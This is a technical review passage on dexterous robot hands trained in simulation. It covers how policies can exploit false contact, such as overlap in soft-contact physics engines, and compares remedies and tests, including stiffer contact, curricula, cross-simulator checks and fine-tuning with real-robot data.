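A policy trained with an overlap penalty can learn to avoid the points where the penalty is computed. Suppose these points lie in rows 5 millimetres apart on a flat fingertip pad. A cube's edge is a right angle, so at depth h it cuts a groove of width 2h into the pad. If the edge runs midway between two rows, it can sink almost 2.5 millimetres without reaching any of the points.

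Training would favour grips that place the edge between the points where the penalty checks for overlap. An evaluation using the same points would miss the overlap, but one with points half a millimetre apart would detect it. The same could happen with overlap that comes and goes between policy steps, if the penalty is computed only once per step.

Shao and Xiao's optimizer also reduces penetration at selected points on the hands. If their 1.5-millimetre check used the same points, both the optimizer and the check would miss an overlap between those points. Abuelsamen therefore recommends measuring depth with code that was not used to compute the reward or to decide when an episode ends.

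### What a useful report would contain

Abuelsamen proposes an evaluation protocol for dexterous hands that includes measures of overlap. Over 100 simulated rollouts, researchers would report the maximum and mean depth in each rollout and the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds 2 millimetres. They would also provide an uncertainty interval, the density of the surface points, the engine's depenetration settings and at least one rendered rollout.

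The number of rollouts matters most when the result is good. If none of 100 rollouts contains a deep overlap, the 95% interval that Abuelsamen uses extends to a true rate of 3.7%. With ten rollouts, it extends to 28%. Ten is the most common number of trials per condition in the surveyed robot experiments, but in simulation it is practical to run hundreds.

The 2-millimetre limit comes from *TopoRetarget* and has no physical basis. Abuelsamen notes that the human grasps in GRAB average 3.25 millimetres of penetration under a similar measurement. In the earlier MuJoCo example, pressing with 10 newtons produces 2 millimetres of penetration, so a slightly firmer grip would exceed the limit through the ordinary softness of simulated contact.

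The overlap part of the protocol doesn't ask for contact forces or collision shapes, and both would make the depths easier to interpret:

| Addition | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Contact force in every frame | Ordinary softness from overlap that the engine has failed to remove |
| Depth on the collision shapes and on the detailed meshes | Overlap that produced forces from overlap that is only visible |
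| Time step, solver iterations and contact softness | A change in the policy from a change in the simulator |

In the MuJoCo example, a finger that stays 2 millimetres inside the object while pressing with only 1 newton is ten times as deep as the contact model predicts, so something other than the pressing force must explain the depth.

Recording all this is feasible. Nvidia's code for assembly tasks already computes overlap depth for its penalty. *DexCanvas* (2025) saves the contact points and forces from the physics engine in every frame of its successful rollouts, and used such rollouts to expand 70 hours of recorded human manipulation to 7,000 hours. However, it counts a rollout as valid if the object stays within 5 centimetres of its recorded path, with no limit on overlap, so a motion that depended on false contact could enter the dataset along with its forces.

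### What the numbers could not prove

Even a complete set of depth measurements would not show that a policy depends on overlap. Suppose a hand succeeds in 90% of the rollouts with deep overlap and in 60% of the others. The overlap may have held the object. But a firm grip also sinks deeper in a soft-contact engine, and it holds better, as it would on a real hand. Early drops could also produce this pattern, because they leave the hand less time to overlap the object.

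Shallow penetration doesn't rule out an exploit, because a policy could turn a cube with many small depenetration pushes. It could also exploit excessive friction or jamming forces, which don't require unusual depth.

To settle the question, researchers need the corrected-physics test, in which they fix the contact error and rerun the policy. The depth and force records would help them choose which rollouts to test first. The best candidates are rollouts in which a finger stays deep in the object while pressing lightly, and rollouts with ordinary contact can serve as controls.

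## Which changes stop a policy from depending on false contact?

More accurate contact physics can remove the false forces, but nobody has measured how much this changes what a robot hand learns. The largest measured improvements on real hands come from training on data from the real robot, which can correct a bad grip whatever its cause. Two 2026 projects got good results on real hands without such data, so errors in simulated contact don't always prevent transfer.

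### More accurate physics

A shorter time step reduces overlap in two ways. First, it gives a fingertip less time to sink in between contact checks, so the one that earlier sank 1.7 millimetres into a cube would sink only 0.4 millimetres if the checks came four times as often. Second, it allows stiffer contact in MuJoCo by lowering the minimum time constant T. In the earlier 10-newton pinch, the minimum T gives a depth of 1.3 millimetres with Dactyl's 8-millisecond step and 0.08 millimetres with a 2-millisecond step. The user has to lower T as well, because shortening the step alone doesn't change the steady depth. Running four times as many steps takes roughly four times as much computation.

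Extra solver iterations reduce the error in the contact forces. For the earlier 100-gram cube between 1-kilogram fingertips, going from eight iterations to 32 cuts the error from about 22% to 0.2%. This requires up to four times as much solver computation but no extra collision checks. Extra iterations do not reduce the resting penetration in MuJoCo's soft contacts.

Neither change repairs a collision shape that differs from the real object. Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022), in *Factory*, worked on this problem for a robot arm that screws nuts onto bolts, where a convex hull would fill in the threads. Their method, which they added to PhysX, has four steps:

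1. Before the simulation starts, the program divides the space around each part into a grid, typically of at least 256 × 256 × 256 cells, and stores each cell's distance to the part's surface. The sign of the distance shows whether the cell is inside or outside.
2. For each triangle on the other part's surface, it finds the point that is closest to the first part or deepest inside it. The stored distances give the depth and the direction in which to push.
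3. It groups neighbouring contacts that face the same way into patches and keeps only a few from each, giving priority to deep ones.
4. The solver computes forces for the contacts that remain.

Discarding most contacts lets the method simulate many more parts in real time. A small nut and bolt produce about 16,000 contacts, and the program keeps about 300. Narang and colleagues estimated that one GPU could simulate only 20 pairs in real time with all the contacts, and about 1,100 with the reduced set. In their test, 1,024 pairs ran in real time. The best earlier general-purpose simulators could simulate only a single pair, at a twentieth of real-time speed.

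The same shapes could give a simulated mug an open handle, but the method had two limitations that matter for hands. It did not reliably handle thin-walled objects such as bottles, and bodies could sink into large flat surfaces because it creates one contact per triangle. A cube is prone to this sinking because each face may consist of only two triangles unless the modeller divides it further.

Narang and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to tighten a nut, and it succeeded in 85.6% of 1,024 episodes. They took this success as evidence that the simulator is robust, because learning agents commonly exploit a simulator's inaccuracies. But a policy that exploited an inaccuracy would also have scored well. The fingertip forces are more informative, because they fell in the middle of the range recorded from people tightening nuts with a wrench, even though the reward did not include force.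 They left tests on a real robot to future work.

Overlap persisted even with these detailed shapes. Tang and colleagues used the same contact method for their peg-inserting arm and still had to both discard episodes and reduce rewards to counter overlap, because neither measure was enough alone. Without randomized physics, their real arm succeeded in 83% to 99% of 600 trials, depending on the task. They compared the overlap measures only in simulation, so the robot trials don't show how much avoiding overlap contributed to this success.

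### Help that fades during training

Some training methods start with deliberately inaccurate physics. For example, gravity is weak at first and increases to normal as the policy improves. At a tenth of normal gravity, the earlier two-finger pinch needs only a tenth of the force, so the policy can earn reward for a weak grip before it learns a strong one.

In *DexMachina* (Mandi, Hou and colleagues, 2025), two simulated robot hands copy a person handling a hinged object, such as a waffle iron that has to open and close in mid-air. Virtual springs and dampers pull the object along its recorded path, so the hands can practise the whole sequence without dropping it. The program then weakens the springs in stages, multiplying their strength by a factor below 1 whenever the recent averages of four rewards are all above their thresholds. One reward is for the object's path, two are for moving like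 the human and one is for touching the right places. Once the spring strength falls to 0.01, the program sets it to zero.

The last step matters because a weak spring could still carry part of the object's weight. The springs' strength falls only while rewards stay high, so a training run that stalls could end with the springs still on. To show that a policy no longer relies on the springs, researchers have to switch them off completely and count successes from the usual starting positions.

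A curriculum can fail this test. Mandi and colleagues rebuilt ManipTrans for comparison, a method that relaxes gravity, friction and the allowed tracking error but does not move the object. The policy earned a high task reward at first, then got worse as the conditions tightened and did not recover. It ended up not clearly better than a policy trained without a curriculum. This result is consistent with lasting dependence on easier physics, although the original ManipTrans used a different simulator and might have done better there.

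Policies trained with the virtual springs clearly outperformed the alternatives on most of the long tasks, across four types of hand. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists the technique among the standard approaches to two-handed tasks. But success without the springs shows only that the policy no longer relies on them. Mandi and colleagues trained in Genesis, which follows MuJoCo's rules for soft contact, so a policy could still depend on that softness. They couldn't check this on the real hands because they had no access to them.

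*QuasiSim* (2024) applies the idea to contact. It starts with very soft contact and few constraints, then stiffens the contact springs and shortens the distance at which they act. At each stage, a program adjusts the hand's planned motion until the object follows its path again. Doubling the stiffness of a simple contact spring halves the overlap at the same grip force, so a hold that needs 2 millimetres of overlap should stop working at some stage, and the program then has to find another. Of these curricula, this one acts most directly on false contact. However, it adjusts a planned motion, not a policy that reacts to the object, and it can't remove errors that remain in the stiffest model.

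### The same policy in a second simulator

Running a finished policy in another simulator can show whether it depends on false contact, without retraining or a robot. The test is most useful when the two engines treat contact differently. According to *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), the DART engine computes forces that prevent bodies from overlapping at the next time step, whereas MuJoCo allows overlap. A grip that works only because the fingers sink into the object should therefore fail when the policy moves from MuJoCo to DART.

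Figures from such tests are hard to find for many-fingered hands turning objects. The closest come from *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), which trained robot policies in Bullet to take an object from a simulated human hand, then ran them unchanged in Isaac Gym. The success rate of an earlier method, GA-DDPG, fell below 20%. The paper's own method also got worse but still succeeded more often.

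The failures don't look like the result of losing a contact exploit. With GA-DDPG, the robot often missed the object or grasped only part of it. The researchers traced part of their own method's decline to a network that started the grasp at the wrong moment. Differences in motion or timing could cause both problems, even if the two engines simulated contact equally well.

A policy can also pass a test in a second simulator without showing that it can manage without false contact. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a policy for picking up mugs by the handle from PhysX to Newton, where it still performed well. The robot was an arm with a two-jaw gripper. In Newton, the researchers counted a grasp only after both jaws touched the handle, then used a standard procedure to steady and lift the mug. The test shows that the policy could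 still find the handle and close the gripper at the right time, but it provides little evidence about holding, where false contact would help most.

Changing the contact settings within one engine gives a cleaner comparison, because the joints and motors stay the same. For a policy trained in MuJoCo, a researcher could lower T from 20 to 10 and then 5 milliseconds, which reduces the depth of the 10-newton pinch from 2 millimetres to 0.5 and then 0.13. All runs should use a 2-millisecond step, because Dactyl's longer step is too long for T = 5. About 200 episodes per setting would usually be enough to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%. A fall would suggest that the policy depends on soft contact, but it would not prove an exploit, because stiffer contact also makes collisions more abrupt.

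Neither kind of test can expose an error that both simulations share. Moving a policy from MuJoCo to Genesis is a weak check on soft contact because the two use similar rules. If the user loads the same simplified mug into both engines, the hole in its handle can be filled in both. Both simulations can also have motors with no realistic torque limit.

A motion that depends on the simulator's contact errors should fail on a real hand. *DEXTERA* (2026) replayed simulated motions on a physical robot, and 343 of 390 trials succeeded (88%), so most of these motions evidently did not need impossible contact. Yet policies trained only on simulated data averaged 29.2% success on the robot. The replays and the policy tests may not have covered identical tasks, but the difference suggests that many of the policies' failures had other causes, such as difficulty reacting to small errors.

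### Correcting the policy with real data

Adding real demonstrations to the training data raised that average to 61.9%. Success improved in 17 of 18 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Three projects with many-fingered hands also accept that the simulator is imperfect and correct the policy afterwards:

| Task | Real training data | Trained in simulation only | With real data |
|---|---|---|---|
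| Spinning a pen (2024) | 45 recordings | 24% success | 65% success |
| Turning a screwdriver (2025) | 72 recordings | 42% of the required turns | 95% |
| Flipping a box or phone (2026) | 30 recordings per object | 7 of 50 trials | 43 of 50 trials |
| Turning three screwdrivers (2026) | 10 recordings per screwdriver | 26% of a full turn | 95% |

The pen figures are averages over ten objects. The 2025 screwdriver figures come from ten trials per policy, and the 2026 figures come from 25 trials of each policy on each screwdriver.

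In *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy in Isaac Gym with privileged state. They then replayed 15 of its recorded motions on a real Allegro Hand and kept a trial only if the pen turned more than a full circle. They used 15 such trials for each of three objects to fine-tune a second policy, which received only joint positions and past commands. They counted this second policy as successful in a trial if it turned the object at least half a circle.

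This selection can remove motions that depend on false contact without identifying them. If a recorded motion works only because a finger sinks into the pen, it should fail on the real hand and never enter the new training data. The replays succeeded in 30% to 78% of trials, depending on the object, which is also evidence against widespread exploits. For three objects, Wang and colleagues ran another 50 trials each from randomly chosen grasps. The adjusted policy succeeded in 74% to 82% of them, compared with 34% to 54% for replay. They concluded that even extensive domain randomization could not close the physics gap for this task.

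*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* relies on an operator to prevent failures during data collection. The simulation-trained policy, which never finished driving a screw on its own, moves the fingers while the operator steers the wrist and decides when the fingers should turn. A new policy then learns from the recordings to control both the arm and the hand.

The new policy also received touch signals and a short history of its observations, so better contact was not the only change. With neither addition, it completed 69% of the required turns, which was about half of the total improvement. On nuts of four shapes, the full version completed 95% to 99%, compared with 30% to 75% without touch and history.

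In *ReDex*, a person corrects single fingers by hand. The operator selects a finger, the program loosens its joints, and the operator moves it while the original policy controls the others. A recorded position alone would not reproduce how hard the finger pressed, so the program computes a joint target slightly beyond it:

a = q + K⁻¹Jᵀf.

Here q is the measured joint position, f is the measured fingertip force, Jᵀ converts that force into joint torques, and K is a chosen stiffness. A new policy learns from these targets and takes the fingertip forces as input.

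For the box, the correction was to pull the thumb back slightly so that the box could turn. The operators needed 2.4 minutes of guidance for 30 recordings, compared with 13.2 minutes when they guided the thumb and index finger throughout. The original policy presumably flipped the box in simulation without this movement. Lower friction or a thumb that sank into the box as it turned could explain that. The researchers tested neither explanation, but this policy would be a good candidate for the corrected-physics test.

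Real data alone did not guarantee an improvement. The original policy flipped the box in 4 of 25 trials, and the new one flipped it in 20. Two other methods used the same recordings to learn small adjustments to the original policy, but they succeeded in only 3 and 1 of 25 trials. The more successful approach also needs a new policy for each object, and the researchers warn that these policies may be less adaptable than the simulation-trained one.

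### Transfer without real training data

*SimToolReal* (Kedia, Lum and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy entirely in simulation and used it with real hammers, brushes, spatulas and other tools. The policy used a 22-joint hand mounted on a robot arm. In training, the policy moved random shapes made of a handle and a head to random positions, while random forces and torques disturbed the object to encourage firm grasps. On the real robot, it had to move each tool through a series of positions taken from a video of a person.

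The tests covered 24 tasks with 12 tools, in 120 trials. In a sweeping task that required turning a brush by 90 degrees in the hand, the robot reached an average of 82.7% of the target positions over five trials. A method that kept its first grasp and moved only the arm reached 10.8%. Across all tasks, 43.7% of failures occurred because the cameras lost track of the tool. Drops caused 34.5%, incomplete turns in the hand 18.2% and failed grasps 3.6%, so at most 56.3% of the failures could have started with bad contact.

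The reward also removes one incentive for a false clamp. The policy earns progress reward only when the object comes closer to its target than ever before, so it earns none for holding the object still nearby. *DeXtreme*, by contrast, rewards the policy at every step for keeping the object close. A false clamp that also let the hand move the object could still earn progress reward, and random pushes would not necessarily dislodge it.

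In *Dex-One2Many*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-joint hand in simulation on five tasks, each based on a single human video. The hand succeeded in 75% of real trials with starting and target positions not shown in the video. Many training episodes began with the object already in the hand. The researchers had tested these grasps under external forces and discarded starting states that were unstable or collided with the scene. This screening could remove some false holds at the start of an episode, but the policy could still learn one later.

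These results show that a hand trained in simulation can work without real-world corrections, but they don't show that this holds for the tasks in the table above. Kedia and colleagues measured how closely the tool followed its path, not whether it drove a nail or tightened a screw, and they caution that tasks involving high forces may fail even when the path is right. Their robot also followed the path less closely with heavy or thin tools, doing worse with a 331-gram mallet than with a 36-gram hammer, and worse with a spatula about 1 centimetre thick than with one about 3 centimetres thick. Weak motors or a slippery handle could explain this, but so could a grip that was easier to hold in simulation than in reality.
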